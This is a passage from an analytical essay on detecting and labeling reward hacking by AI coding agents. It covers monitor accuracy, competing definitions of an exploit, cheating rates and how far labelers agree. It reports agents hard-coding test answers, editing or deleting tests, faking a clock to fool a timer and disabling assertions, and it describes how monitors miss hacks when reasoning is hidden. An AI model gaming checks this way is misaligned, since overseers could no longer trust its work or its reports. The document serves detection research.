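Belenky and colleagues also trained small encoders, models that turn a trajectory into a list of numbers for a simple classifier to use. The encoder that received the agent's prose caught 83% of hacks at a 5% false-positive rate. A separate encoder trained without the prose caught 23%, though it still received the task description and the terminal's output along with the agent's actions.

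The encoder without prose did best when an agent used telltale commands, such as a search for files with "verify" in their names. The hacks it missed mostly looked like ordinary file exploration. The agent listed folders, searched for words and opened files, and the command that opens an answer key is the same one that opens a manual.

A better classifier might find more evidence in the same commands, so neither 23% nor 44% is a limit on what a classifier could achieve. The encoder has only 14 million parameters, and Belenky and colleagues trained it on a laptop. Its test was also harder than the judge's, because the legitimate examples included trajectories in which agents were told to hack but either solved the task properly or earned no reward.

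### Evidence of purpose, or talk about cheating?

The simplest explanation for these results is that prose contains information about purpose. An agent may write that it will hard-code three values because the checker tests only three inputs, but the finished program contains only the values. *CoT Monitoring* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues) likewise found that monitoring a model's written reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. In Belenky and colleagues' test on 167 hacks, the encoder without prose found only seven that the full encoder had missed.

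However, a classifier can get much of the same benefit by learning how people and models talk about cheating. Belenky and colleagues reworded the prose in 30 hacks that their full encoder had caught, using neutral technical language and leaving the commands unchanged. The encoder then missed seven of the 30.

The GPT-5.4 judge also gave high suspicion scores to such talk. The median score was 0.94 for trajectories in which agents were told to hack but earned no reward by hacking, compared with 0.05 for ordinary honest trajectories. Belenky and colleagues consider the high scores correct because those trajectories do discuss cheating. A developer who wants to remove exploits would have to count many of these trajectories as false positives, although some of the agents may have tried to cheat and failed.

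Hate-speech classifiers make a similar mistake. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech, but Teaching the Distinction Helps* (2024) describes systems that flag people who quote hateful language to oppose it. An exploit filter with this weakness might remove a blog post that warns programmers not to delete failing tests, but keep a commit that deletes a failing test under the message "clean up tests".

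Even good classifiers have trouble with exploits that don't show in a model's written reasoning. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), the monitors' biggest failures were missed hacks. The models' written reasoning either looked compliant or shrank to uninformative phrases, while the hack appeared in the final output. A stronger monitor helped only when the reasoning contained relevant information.

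METR's results suggest the opposite. Its MALT dataset includes 103 examples of unprompted reward hacking, and hiding the models' reasoning made little difference to how well monitors detected hacking. METR suspects this is because a hack has to appear in the agent's output, such as its code. But only a few of the hacking trajectories had visible reasoning, so the comparison is weak evidence. METR also found some of the hacks by searching for words such as "cheating" and "hack", which would tend to miss hacks the model didn't mention.

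One of METR's examples shows that a monitor can fail even when the evidence is in the text. An agent that had to make a program faster instead changed the clock so that the scoring program would measure a thousandth of the real time. A comment in the code described the trick, but the monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the attempt a suspicion score of 0 out of 10. A better classifier could avoid this error without more context.

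An admission in the prose can make an exploit nearly certain, but the lack of one is weak evidence either way, because people doing ordinary work rarely explain that they aren't cheating. Recall measured on exploits with commentary will therefore probably be higher than recall on exploits without it.

### From agent trajectories to web pages and repositories

The percentages from *Terminal Wrench* probably don't carry over to training text. The models hacked because they were told to, and hacks outnumbered honest trajectories. In a training collection, exploits might be 1% of the texts or less, and nobody asked for most of them.

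Missing context should also matter for labeling code repositories, probably more than it does for trajectories. Even a stripped trajectory includes the task, the commands in order and their results, while a code file usually has only the finished code. Some exploits are still visible there, such as the hard-coded answers in the grid-coloring program. But if a programmer copied the answer from somewhere forbidden, the file could look just like honest work. With trajectories, a labeler can also compare several agents' attempts at the same task, whereas a repository usually has only one solution to each problem.

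People on web forums often explain what they are trying to do, which can make an exploit easier to recognize there than in code. But they also warn about exploits, joke about them and teach others how to prevent them, so a classifier that relies on vocabulary would probably produce many false positives.

Measuring how well a classifier works on such text is also harder. Bercovich and colleagues knew which agents had been told to hack and whether each attempt had passed the checks. They used a language model and manual spot-checks to decide which attempts were exploits, so even their labels may have missed some subtle ones. When a code file comes without its ticket, the people checking the classifier usually have no more information than it does. Even if they agree with it 95% of the time, they and the classifier could be making the same mistake about the six lines.

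## Can a written definition settle the doubtful cases?

Even a labeler who has the ticket, the commit messages and the whole project still needs a written definition of what counts as an exploit, and people have written quite different ones. Most of these definitions depend on what the task's author wanted, what the work achieved, or which acts it involved.

### Intent, outcome or a list of forbidden acts

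The familiar definition of an exploit as an action that defeats its author's purpose is an *intent definition*, so the labeler has to know that purpose to apply it.

Under an *outcome definition*, work is an exploit if it passes the test but doesn't complete the real task. Khalifa and colleagues count hacks this way in *Countdown-Code*. The labeler doesn't have to know what anyone wanted beyond the finished task, but does need a better check than the one the work passed.

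Under a *list definition*, an exploit is any act on a list. The labeler needs only the list and a record of what happened.

The table below applies these definitions to four items. The list is short and suits tests of coding agents: reading answers from the test file, hard-coding answers to known inputs, and editing or deleting tests.

| Item | Intent | Outcome | List |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mocked service:** a programmer submits the six-line payment test instead of the connection a colleague asked for | Exploit | Exploit | Not an exploit |
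| **Hard-coded special case:** a program stores the answers to three test inputs and still fails a fourth test | Exploit | Not an exploit | Exploit |
| **Undocumented call:** an app uses an internal Android function to find all of a phone's memory cards | Depends on whose intent | Not an exploit | Not an exploit |
| **Deleted test file:** an agent solves the problem, passes the tests and then deletes them | Not an exploit | Not an exploit | Exploit |

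The list misses the mocked service because it doesn't include mocks. Adding them would catch this case, but it would also catch the ordinary test of checkout(), which consists of the same six lines. A narrower entry, such as "mocking the thing you were asked to build", would separate the two. But a labeler can't apply that entry without knowing the request, so it is really an intent definition written as a list entry.

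The program with the stored answers passes three tests in a way the author would reject, and hard-coding is on the list. The outcome definition excludes it only because the attempt failed. Excluding failed hacks makes sense for someone correcting a benchmark score, since they don't distort it, but less sense for someone choosing training text, because the program demonstrates the trick whether or not it worked.

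The app with the undocumented call does its job, and the list has no entry for such calls. The intent definition gives two answers because the app does what its user wants but not what Google wants. Even the outcome could change, because the app would stop finding the cards if Google removed the function.

In the case of the deleted test file, the program works, and the deletion did not help it pass. Whoever wrote the tests presumably wanted to keep them, so the agent did something wrong, but it did not game anything. The deletion counts as exploitative only under the list, because actions are on the list regardless of their motive or effect.

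The definitions disagree about every item in the table, even though the table includes the relevant facts. Labelers have fewer facts about most training text, and a file of finished code often cannot run on its own, so a list of acts may be the only definition that a developer can apply to millions of files. Even with a list, labelers cannot detect some of the acts from the file. For example, a deleted test leaves no trace in the remaining code.

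### One set of runs, three different rates

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) ran into these disagreements in *EvilGenie* while measuring how often coding agents cheat. They took 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, and gave each agent a folder with the problem statement, a solution template, a file of test cases and the script that runs them. The agent had ten minutes and could read or change any of the files. The researchers also held back 30% of the test cases, up to ten per problem, without telling the agents.

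They tested OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models date from 2025, so the results matter here mainly for how they change with the definition.

Gabor and colleagues count hard-coded answers and most changes to the test files as reward hacking. They have a separate category for *heuristic solutions*, which follow some real method but do not solve the problem in general. For example, a program might work out the answer for small inputs and return 0 for all large ones, because 0 is usually right. They call this misaligned behavior but not blatant reward hacking, and acknowledge that it might be a reasonable best effort from an agent that cannot find the full solution.

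On the 145 problems with sound tests, Claude Code hard-coded answers in 2.1% of runs and gave heuristic solutions in 20.7%. Its exploit rate is therefore about 2% or about 23%, depending on whether heuristic solutions count. The published breakdown by test results also makes it possible to work out a rate under an outcome definition:

| What counts as an exploit | Runs out of 145 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
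| Hard-coding answers | 3 | 2.1% |
| Passing the visible tests without a full solution | 9 | 6.2% |
| Hard-coding answers or giving a heuristic solution | 33 | 22.8% |

Seven of the nine runs in the middle row, one hard-coded program and six heuristic ones, are also among the 33 below them. The other two are honest programs that were too slow for a hidden test. The remaining 26 of the 33 hard-coded or heuristic programs failed the visible tests, so an outcome definition excludes them.

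Hidden tests are also an imperfect way to apply an outcome definition. Three of the six heuristic programs passed all the visible and hidden tests, and the researchers realized the programs were incomplete only by reading the code.

The choice of definition also changes how the agents compare. Gemini changed a test file in one run and deleted a test file after passing in five other runs. If deletions don't count, Gemini and Codex each have one clear case of reward hacking in 145 runs. If deletions and heuristic solutions both count, Gemini has six cases and Codex has two.

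Rates from different sources are even harder to compare. Anthropic reported that its classifier flagged 14% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs on a set of tasks prone to reward hacking. Gabor and colleagues could not tell whether that figure included heuristic solutions. When they used GPT-5 as a judge on all 154 of their problems, it flagged 4.5% of Claude Code's runs if heuristic solutions were excluded and 25.3% if they were included. The 14% is not especially close to either rate, but the tasks also differed, which could explain the gap by itself.

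The written definitions did not draw a sharp line between the categories. Under the judge's instructions, "returning specific outputs for known test inputs" without solving the general problem is reward hacking, while detecting test patterns and returning precomputed answers is a heuristic, which the instructions note may be a valid optimization. Programs often store answers for good reasons, such as keeping a table of small prime numbers to avoid recalculating them. A judge who finds a table of stored answers has to decide what it is for, which again means judging intent.

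### When the tests are wrong

The remaining nine problems had faulty tests. Some accepted only one answer when the problem allowed several, and others contradicted the problem statement. Codex hard-coded answers in four of nine runs on these problems (44.4%), compared with one of 145 (0.7%) on problems with sound tests. Claude Code did so in three of the nine and Gemini in two.

With only nine runs, the true rate for Codex could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 79%, even if these problems were a random sample of all problems with faulty tests. The researchers also found two of the nine problems while reviewing the agents' runs by hand. They mostly reviewed runs that a judge or test had flagged, so a problem was probably more likely to be included if an agent had done something suspicious on it, which would push the rate up.

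The bigger difficulty is deciding what the agents should have done. Suppose the task is to print any two whole numbers that add up to 10, but the test accepts only 3 and 7. An agent's correct program prints 4 and 6, so it fails. The agent could add a line that prints 3 and 7 for this input, or change the test to accept every correct pair.

If the problem statement takes precedence, the program was already finished when it failed the test. The added line only satisfies a faulty test, and changing the test is a repair. But a programmer given tests with a job can usually assume that the work has to pass them, and in a contest the judge's verdict is final. If the test takes precedence, adding the line is the only way to deliver what the job requires, and changing the test is tampering.

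Both readings are reasonable. The statement describes what the author wanted more fully than the test does, and the author would probably fix the test if someone pointed out the mistake. But an agent that may overrule any test it considers wrong will sometimes overrule a correct one, and a person who relies on the tests would not find out. More context would not show which reading is right, because the author left two conflicting instructions and probably never noticed.

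Under an outcome definition, the added line isn't an exploit, since 3 and 7 is a correct answer and the program still handles other inputs correctly. Gabor and colleagues think this may be why their agents hard-coded so often. In *ImpossibleBench*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, the tests require wrong answers. The hacking rate there on comparable problems was around 0% for GPT-5 and 5% for Claude Sonnet 4. Models may be more willing to hard-code an answer that is correct but not the only one.

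Gabor and colleagues classify hard-coding as reward hacking even on the faulty problems, but concede that "fixing" a test to accept all correct answers could be benign or even desirable. They also made exceptions to their own categories. On one problem, the tests demanded a different number of decimal places for each answer. The agent calculated the answers correctly, then hard-coded the number of decimals for known cases. GPT-5 flagged this as reward hacking, which is a fair reading of its instructions, but the researchers overruled it because the agent had bypassed only the formatting.

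### How governments define cheating

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, has published a definition of evaluation cheating. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* defines it as exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how the evaluators built it, so that the solution "subverts the validity of the measurement". The paper divides cheating into two kinds. In *solution contamination*, the model gets information that improperly reveals the answer, such as a published walkthrough. In *grader gaming*, it earns a high score from the automatic scoring without fulfilling the spirit of the task.

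This is an intent definition, and the intent that counts is the evaluator's. According to *Background*, from CAISI's parent agency, NIST, a model can cheat without breaking a rule in the prompt, and it doesn't matter whether the model understood or should have understood what the evaluator expected. The aim is to protect the measurement, and an unintended solution spoils it regardless of what the model understood or whether it broke a rule.

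The reference to measurement settles some cases that would otherwise be debatable. In one cybersecurity task that CAISI describes, GPT-4o was supposed to use a particular software flaw to send a server into an endless loop. Instead, it sent the server an endless stream of random data until the server stopped responding, and the scoring program accepted that. An attacker who wanted the server offline might not care which method worked, but the evaluators wanted to know whether the model could exploit the flaw.

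In another case, a program contained an assertion (a check that stops the program if something is wrong) that failed when some entries overlapped. The bug report suggested removing the duplicates. OpenAI's o4-mini turned off the check instead, and the tests passed. Programmers sometimes remove a mistaken check, so a list with the entry "no disabled assertions" would also flag legitimate fixes. CAISI could judge this case because it had the bug report.

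CAISI treats failed attempts separately. o4-mini edited test files in eight of 498 bug-fixing tasks, but the scoring system restored the original files before grading. A definition that lists exploitative actions would count all eight, while one based on outcomes would count none.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) puts more weight on stated limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as going outside a task's scope or breaking an explicit rule to reach the goal by a shortcut the task was not meant to permit. The label does not necessarily imply an intent to deceive. When AISI asked models about actions it had classified as cheating, the models often described those actions as allowed, perhaps because of a genuine misunderstanding.

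Relying on stated rules is fairer to those who must follow them, but only if the rules are good. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* acknowledges that CAISI's own rules were flawed. In the cybersecurity tasks, CAISI had forbidden models to look up details about a flaw, although it thought they could reasonably download the program's source code, as human researchers would. It also hadn't told models that they had to use the specified flaw, so a model that crashed the server another way had broken no rule. CAISI has since allowed models to download the source code and now counts such crashes as failures.

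### Vehicles in the park

Legal philosophers have argued about the same two mistakes for decades, usually using the example of an invented rule that forbids vehicles in a park. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, observed that the rule plainly covers cars but may or may not cover bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. A general word has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases. Someone has to decide whether the word applies to these cases, because they do not arrive "neatly labeled".

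On this view, a written definition of an exploit would settle the core cases and leave the doubtful ones to judgment. Fuller replied in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958) that even the core cases depend on the rule's purpose. Suppose some residents want to put a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. A truck is surely a vehicle, but it is doubtful that a rule against vehicles in the park should exclude the memorial. According to Schauer's *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008), Fuller insisted that a rule's language could never determine a legal outcome by itself.

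Fuller's other example is a rule against sleeping in railway stations. One man dozes off upright at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train. Another has settled in for the night with a blanket and pillow, but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. Only the man waiting for his train has slept in the station, but the rule is clearly aimed at the one with the pillow. An agent that deletes the tests after passing them is like the passenger, because it has done what the rule lists without causing the harm, while the programmer who mocks the payment service is like the man with the pillow.

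Experiments suggest that most people consider both a rule's wording and its purpose, but to varying degrees. Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, told 272 volunteers about a restaurant owner who banned dogs to spare customers the nuisance after one had run around and barked. Of those who judged a quiet dog in a purse, 90% said that it broke the rule, compared with 48% for a guide dog. The volunteers split almost evenly on the guide dog even though they knew the rule, its purpose and the facts, and overwhelmingly agreed that a guide dog is a dog.

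In another experiment, 200 volunteers judged cases under four rules, which included a ban on shoes in the house. The examples in this table illustrate the types of case, and the percentages are estimates across all four rules:

| Type of case | Example under "no shoes in the house" | Judged a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the wording and the purpose | Dirty boots | 93% |
| Breaks only the wording | Brand-new shoes | 62% |
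| Breaks only the purpose | Muddy bare feet | 22% |
| Breaks neither | Clean bare feet | 4% |

An exploit satisfies the wording of a task but defeats its purpose, as muddy bare feet do with a no-shoes rule. If labelers judge code the way these volunteers judged the shoe rule, a guideline that asks whether the agent broke the rules would lead most of them to pass the exploits it is meant to catch. The guideline should ask whether the agent defeated the purpose of the task.

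Small changes to the questions can also affect how people apply a rule. In an experiment with 364 people, some participants judged only whether someone had broken a rule, and some also judged whether the case fit the rule's wording. Participants in these two groups rated violations of wording alone and of purpose alone about equally, at 3.5 on a seven-point scale. Others also judged whether the person was morally to blame. They rated violations of wording alone at 4.6 and violations of purpose alone at 3.5. Struchiner and colleagues suggest that a separate question about blame leads people to keep blame out of their judgment of the rule. A labeling form that asks about blame as well as the label could therefore get more literal answers than one that asks only for the label. The participants were volunteers reading short stories about people, so the size of the effect on code labels is unknown.

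People also judge using a loophole more mildly than open disobedience. *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning* (Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman, 2021) found this with adults and children. *Skirting the Sacred* reports the same result for neutral situations in an experiment with 360 people, but when the conduct was morally wrong, participants judged using a loophole to be as bad as refusing outright. A labeler who thinks of a faked payment test as deceiving a colleague may therefore be stricter than one who thinks of it as beating a scoring program.

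Some definitions based on intent also depend on what the person who acted had in mind. Murthy, Bridgers and colleagues, in *Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior*, point out that people who exploit a loophole understand what the other person meant and choose a different reading. They warn that describing AI systems this way treats them too much like people. If the label required that understanding, a labeler would have to show that a model understood the task and evaded it on purpose. CAISI's definition avoids this problem because it depends only on the evaluator's intent.

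### Choosing a rule and sticking to it

A developer could reply that everyone only needs to apply the label "exploit" the same way, even if it doesn't capture the word's true meaning. The developer could define any change to a test file as an exploit and accept that this will include a few harmless deletions.

Schauer has defended literal rules in law on similar grounds. As Struchiner and colleagues summarize the argument, applying a rule's text takes less time and fewer resources than working out the best decision in each case. It may also produce fewer mistakes overall, because judges often err when they try to weigh every consideration. Clear wording also lets people who disagree about values know what to expect from one another.

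These benefits apply to labeling too. A program can easily find every changed test file in a set of trajectories. If one model changes test files in 4% of runs and its successor does so in 1% of runs on the same tasks, the behavior has become rarer, whatever one calls it. Shared rules also make results from different organizations easier to compare. CAISI ran its bug-fixing tasks with internet access while others ran them without, and discovered the difference only by reading the others' transcripts. It also reports that its automated reviewers raised fewer false alarms after it clarified the task rules.

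However, a written definition has doubtful cases of its own. In the one run where Gemini changed a test script without deleting it, it tried to fix what it took to be a fault in the script's input handling and also removed the time limit. Its solution was correct and passed the original script. "Any change to a test file" clearly covers this run, but under "any change that makes the tests easier to pass", people would disagree about whether removing a time limit counts if the program never needed the extra time.

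A list also goes out of date as agents find new ways to cheat. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a scoring guide with categories for the known risks of each benchmark, examples of what to include and exclude, and an "other" category for cheating that fits none of them. The "other" category lets reviewers label some new kinds of cheating, but they must judge those cases by the purpose of the task alone.

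The biggest drawback of the rule is that its mistakes become hard to see. Of the 1,000 identical copies of the six-line payment test, 300 came from exploits, so the lowest possible error rate was 30%. If the developer now stipulates that mocking a payment service is always an exploit, every copy gets the same label and that minimum falls to zero, but 700 of the labels are wrong by the developer's original standard. If the developer stipulates that mocking is never an exploit, the labels are just as consistent, but all 300 exploits stay in the training set. A classifier could get a perfect score on a test set labeled by either rule.

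## How far do labelers agree, and what does their agreement show?

Developers usually check labels by having two labelers mark the same texts independently and counting how often they give the same answer. When exploits are rare, this count can be very high even if the labelers hardly ever flag the same text.

### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two labelers read the same 10,000 texts, and each flags 120 of them as exploitative.

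| | Second labeler flags | Second labeler passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First labeler flags | 20 | 100 | 120 |
| First labeler passes | 100 | 9,780 | 9,880 |
| Total | 120 | 9,880 | 10,000 |

The two labelers agree on 9,800 of 10,000 texts, or 98%, but almost all of those are texts that neither flagged. Of the 220 texts that at least one of them flagged, both flagged only 20.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

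κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of texts on which the labelers agreed, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each had flagged as many texts as they did, but at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. In the example, random labelers would both flag a text with probability 0.012 × 0.012 and both pass it with probability 0.988 × 0.988, so *p*ₑ is about 97.6% and kappa is only 0.16. If each labeler had flagged 100 texts and none of them matched, they would still have agreed on 98% of the collection, with a kappa just below zero.

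The same raw agreement means much more when the labels are evenly split. In *Hippo* (2026), two people labeled 200 records of AI agents using websites, chosen so that a model judge had given each of its two labels to half of them. The two people agreed on 97.5% of the records, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.95. Raw agreement is usually higher than chance-corrected agreement. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a gap of 33 to 41 percentage points for all 21 model judges in its comparison.

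### Two judges and three planted shortcuts

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the larger measurements of agreement on exploits. The researchers gave seven AI agents machine-learning tasks with a shortcut planted in the data. Each agent received a training table and a public test table, and had to write a program to predict a value for each row of the test table. The researchers then scored the program again on hidden data without the shortcut.

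In one task, rows from the same user or device appear in both the training and test tables, so a program can look up part of the answer. In another, every test row has near-copies in the training table with exactly the same answer. The remaining task has nothing to learn because its inputs are random noise and its labels are coin flips, so a program can't be expected to get more than half of the labels right without cheating.

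Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judged 1,258 runs, using the same prompt and the same evidence:

| Task | Opus 4.6 found hacking | GPT-5.4 found hacking | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared users or devices | 81.1% | 84.0% | 96.7% | 0.89 |
| Near-copies | 71.7% | 73.3% | 97.6% | 0.94 |
| Coin flips | 11.7% | 21.0% | 86.4% | 0.52 |
| All runs | 54.8% | 59.4% | 93.6% | 0.87 |

The judges could see each program's score on the hidden data, which made the first two tasks fairly easy to label. In runs labeled as hacking, the median prediction error was about 1.0 higher on the hidden data than on the public test, compared with about 0.01 higher in the other runs. Someone labeling ordinary text has no such score.

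In the coin-flip task, both judges flagged the same 41 runs. GPT-5.4 alone flagged another 47, and Opus 4.6 alone flagged another eight. The choice of judge can therefore greatly change how honest an agent appears. Gemini 3 Flash hacked in 13% of its coin-flip runs according to Opus 4.6 and in 33% according to GPT-5.4.

The rule for these runs was hard to apply. The public test table included the correct answers, which agents were instructed to use only through the official scoring program. In the coin-flip task, agents often read the answers anyway and used them to compare candidate programs. Under the judges' prompt, doing this during exploration was not reward hacking in itself. A run counted as hacking if the submitted program contained an exploit, or if it did better on the public test than on the hidden data in the way the planted shortcut would produce. According to the prompt, ordinary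 optimization could also cause such a gap.

Luck can also cause a gap between the public and hidden scores. The smallest version of the task has 20 test rows, and a program that guesses at random gets at least 14 of them right about 6% of the time. The agents were instructed to keep trying new ideas and to keep whatever improved the score. If an agent tries 20 programs that guess independently, there is about a 70% chance that the best one gets 14 or more right. The submitted program then scores at least 70% in public and about 50% on the hidden data, although its code looks clean.

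One judge could reasonably call this hacking, because the agent searched until it found a program that happened to fit the public answers. Another could say the agent followed its instructions and got a lucky score. The prompt did not say how big a gap had to be to count as hacking, and Prasad and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the judges' different "noise thresholds". For all 41 runs that both judges flagged, the evidence was in the record of what the agent had done and was not directly visible in the submitted code, so a labeler who saw only the code would have had very little to go on.

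The researchers also compared the judges with 31 human labels, mostly on difficult cases. After they excluded cases that a person or a judge had called unclear, 25 remained, and each judge matched the human label in 19 of them. The judges agreed with each other in 23 cases, but their shared answer matched the human label in only 18, which shows that two judges can agree with each other and still disagree with a person. Because the cases were unusually hard, these results do not measure the judges' overall accuracy.

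### Similar rankings, different thresholds

Judges can disagree about how many runs to flag while largely agreeing about which are most suspicious. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) had four models judge AI agents that were repairing broken software systems. Of the same 2,272 runs, Claude Opus 5 flagged 15.0% as suspicious or worse, Opus 5.5 flagged 20.2%, Gemini 3.8 Flash flagged 28.4%, and GPT-6 Astra flagged 68.3%. Kappa for pairs of judges ranged from 0.12 to 0.67.

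Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra agreed on the category of only 51% of runs, with a kappa of 0.20. But they ranked the runs by suspicion similarly, with a correlation of 0.85, the highest of any pair. The published percentages imply that GPT-6 Astra flagged at least 97% of the runs that Opus 5.5 flagged. Their low kappa therefore comes almost entirely from GPT-6 Astra's much lower threshold for suspicion.

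Fu and colleagues caution that none of this shows which judge is more accurate. The sample is also selective, since it leaves out more than 700 runs that at least one judge did not score, mostly because the model refused.

Labelers have less room for this kind of disagreement when they don't have to choose a threshold. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, count a program as a hack only if it contains one of three known tricks, passes the ordinary tests, and fails a stricter test that blocks those tricks. They inspected 400 flagged programs by hand and confirmed that all of them were hacks. This supports the rule's precision, but they didn't inspect unflagged programs, so the check doesn't show how many hacks the rule missed. Some of their models also hard-coded test answers, which the rule does not cover.

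### Eleven datasets with their own labels

Judges in one study at least share a definition, but datasets from different research groups often don't. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined 92,761 entries from eleven public datasets into a common format, and kept the original labels or derived labels from the original data. In one dataset, a hack can be a recommendation letter stuffed with superlatives because the scoring rewards positive words. In *Countdown-Code*, it is a test file rewritten without a particular check. In METR's MALT, hacks include sabotage, which need not raise any score.

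Quan and colleagues tested six models as detectors on 5,021 responses from six of the datasets. They report the AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in Belenky and colleagues' tests. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best detector, Qwen 3.5 Flash, scored 0.962 and classified 93% of responses correctly.

The four strongest detectors that covered all six datasets were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on MALT and TRACE, the two datasets of multi-step agent records, than on the other four datasets. Qwen 3.5 Flash fell from 96.1% to 80.2%. The overall figure reflects little of this drop because MALT and TRACE supplied less than a fifth of the responses. GPT-5 Nano, the weakest detector overall, was 9.4 points more accurate on MALT and TRACE than on the other datasets.

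The researchers also tested whether a detector could learn a notion of hacking that carries over to unfamiliar data. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on five of the datasets, tested it on the sixth, and repeated this for each dataset:

| Dataset left out of training | AUROC before training | AUROC after training |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown-Code | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Jozdien (code and literary tasks) | 0.745 | 0.984 |
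| Matonski (computational problems) | 0.977 | 0.982 |
| MALT | 0.881 | 0.937 |
| TRACE | 0.716 | 0.742 |
| School of Reward Hacks | 0.869 | 0.729 |

Training helped on five of the six datasets, so they evidently have something in common. But it made results much worse on School of Reward Hacks, where each prompt describes a flawed scoring method and a hack is a response that exploits the flaw.

Transfer between formats failed. A detector trained on free-form responses scored 0.997 on other free-form responses but only 0.445 on multiple-choice questions, which is worse than guessing. Many of those questions test whether a model flatters the user by agreeing.

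Differing labels could explain some of these failures. If borderline cases are labeled as hacks in one dataset but not in the others, a detector trained on the others would appear to make errors on that dataset. Noisy labels would also make a dataset look harder than it is, because even a perfect detector would disagree with the incorrect labels.

But the datasets also differ in other ways. The records in MALT and TRACE involve tools and many steps, they contain a different mix of hacks, and their creators elicited and checked the behavior differently. Any of these differences could reduce accuracy even if everyone had used the same definition. The drop on School of Reward Hacks also seems to depend on the training method. When Quan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the detector on the same five datasets, with the same labels, its AUROC on School of Reward Hacks did not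 drop sharply. It rose by about 0.018, which was not statistically significant.

### Why agreement can exceed accuracy

Labelers can agree because they are following the same instructions, even if those instructions are wrong. *BAITBENCH* explicitly prohibited its agents from using the test answers for validation, so an agent that compared candidate programs against those answers to get a better score broke a rule. Britain's AI Security Institute includes breaking an explicit rule to take a shortcut in its definition of cheating, so this could well qualify. But *BAITBENCH* instructed both judge models not to count it as hacking in itself. If both followed that instruction, they would agree about these runs regardless of which definition was better.

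Researchers also tend to remove doubtful cases from test sets. Three engineers who reviewed the TRACE records reached a kappa of 0.82, but *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) excluded the records they rejected, about 19% of the total. Quan and colleagues took their clean MALT examples only from runs labeled exactly "normal". Suppose labelers agree on 99% of clear texts and 60% of doubtful ones. If a fifth of the texts are doubtful, overall agreement is about 91%. Removing the doubtful texts raises it to 99% without any improvement in the labelers' skill.

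Researchers can also move arguable behavior into another category, as Gabor and colleagues did with heuristic solutions. Khalifa and colleagues report moderate to substantial agreement, measured by kappa, between their monitor and human labelers. They put programs that merely overfit the visible tests in a separate category from reward hacking. In their appendix, they explain why each overfitting example belongs in its category but call the reward hacking examples self-explanatory. The separation is sensible, but it probably makes the remaining cases easier to agree on.

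Model judges also tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time would agree on the wrong response for about 0.6% of questions if their errors were independent, but for about 5% at 7.7 times that rate.

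The average correlation between the three judges' errors was 0.56. Hossain and colleagues convert this into an effective number of independent judges:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

Here *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation. By this measure, three matching votes provide little more evidence than one. The questions were not about exploits, so the correlation for exploit labels could be higher or lower.

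A judge may be especially likely to miss an exploit if it would have made the same mistake as the agent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that model judges marked wrong answers as correct when they shared the error, and so overrated less accurate models. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), judges of two different kinds agreed with each other more than with the reference labels. The paper suggests that the judges may all have read the scoring instructions too literally or missed unstated conventions, though its data cannot separate these explanations from others. Reading instructions too literally would be a serious weakness in a labeler of exploits.

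### When disagreement is information

Many language researchers see disagreement between labelers as useful evidence rather than a defect in the labels. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that people often label the same text differently because several answers are plausible, and distinguishes this variation from errors such as lapses of attention. Plank objects to the common practices of taking a majority vote, which records only one answer, and dropping texts with low agreement, which wastes data and can make the trained model worse. Plank recommends publishing each annotator's labels instead.

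Telling variation from error takes some work. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label whether the second sentence in each of 500 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The annotators explained each label in a sentence. At least a month later, they judged all the explanations, including their own, without being told who had written them.

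In one pair, the first sentence was that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the second was that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction. Two others said the first sentence neither contradicted nor implied the second, because it gives only the lowest price. In the second round, the annotator who had chosen contradiction rejected that label, but two colleagues found the explanation for it reasonable.

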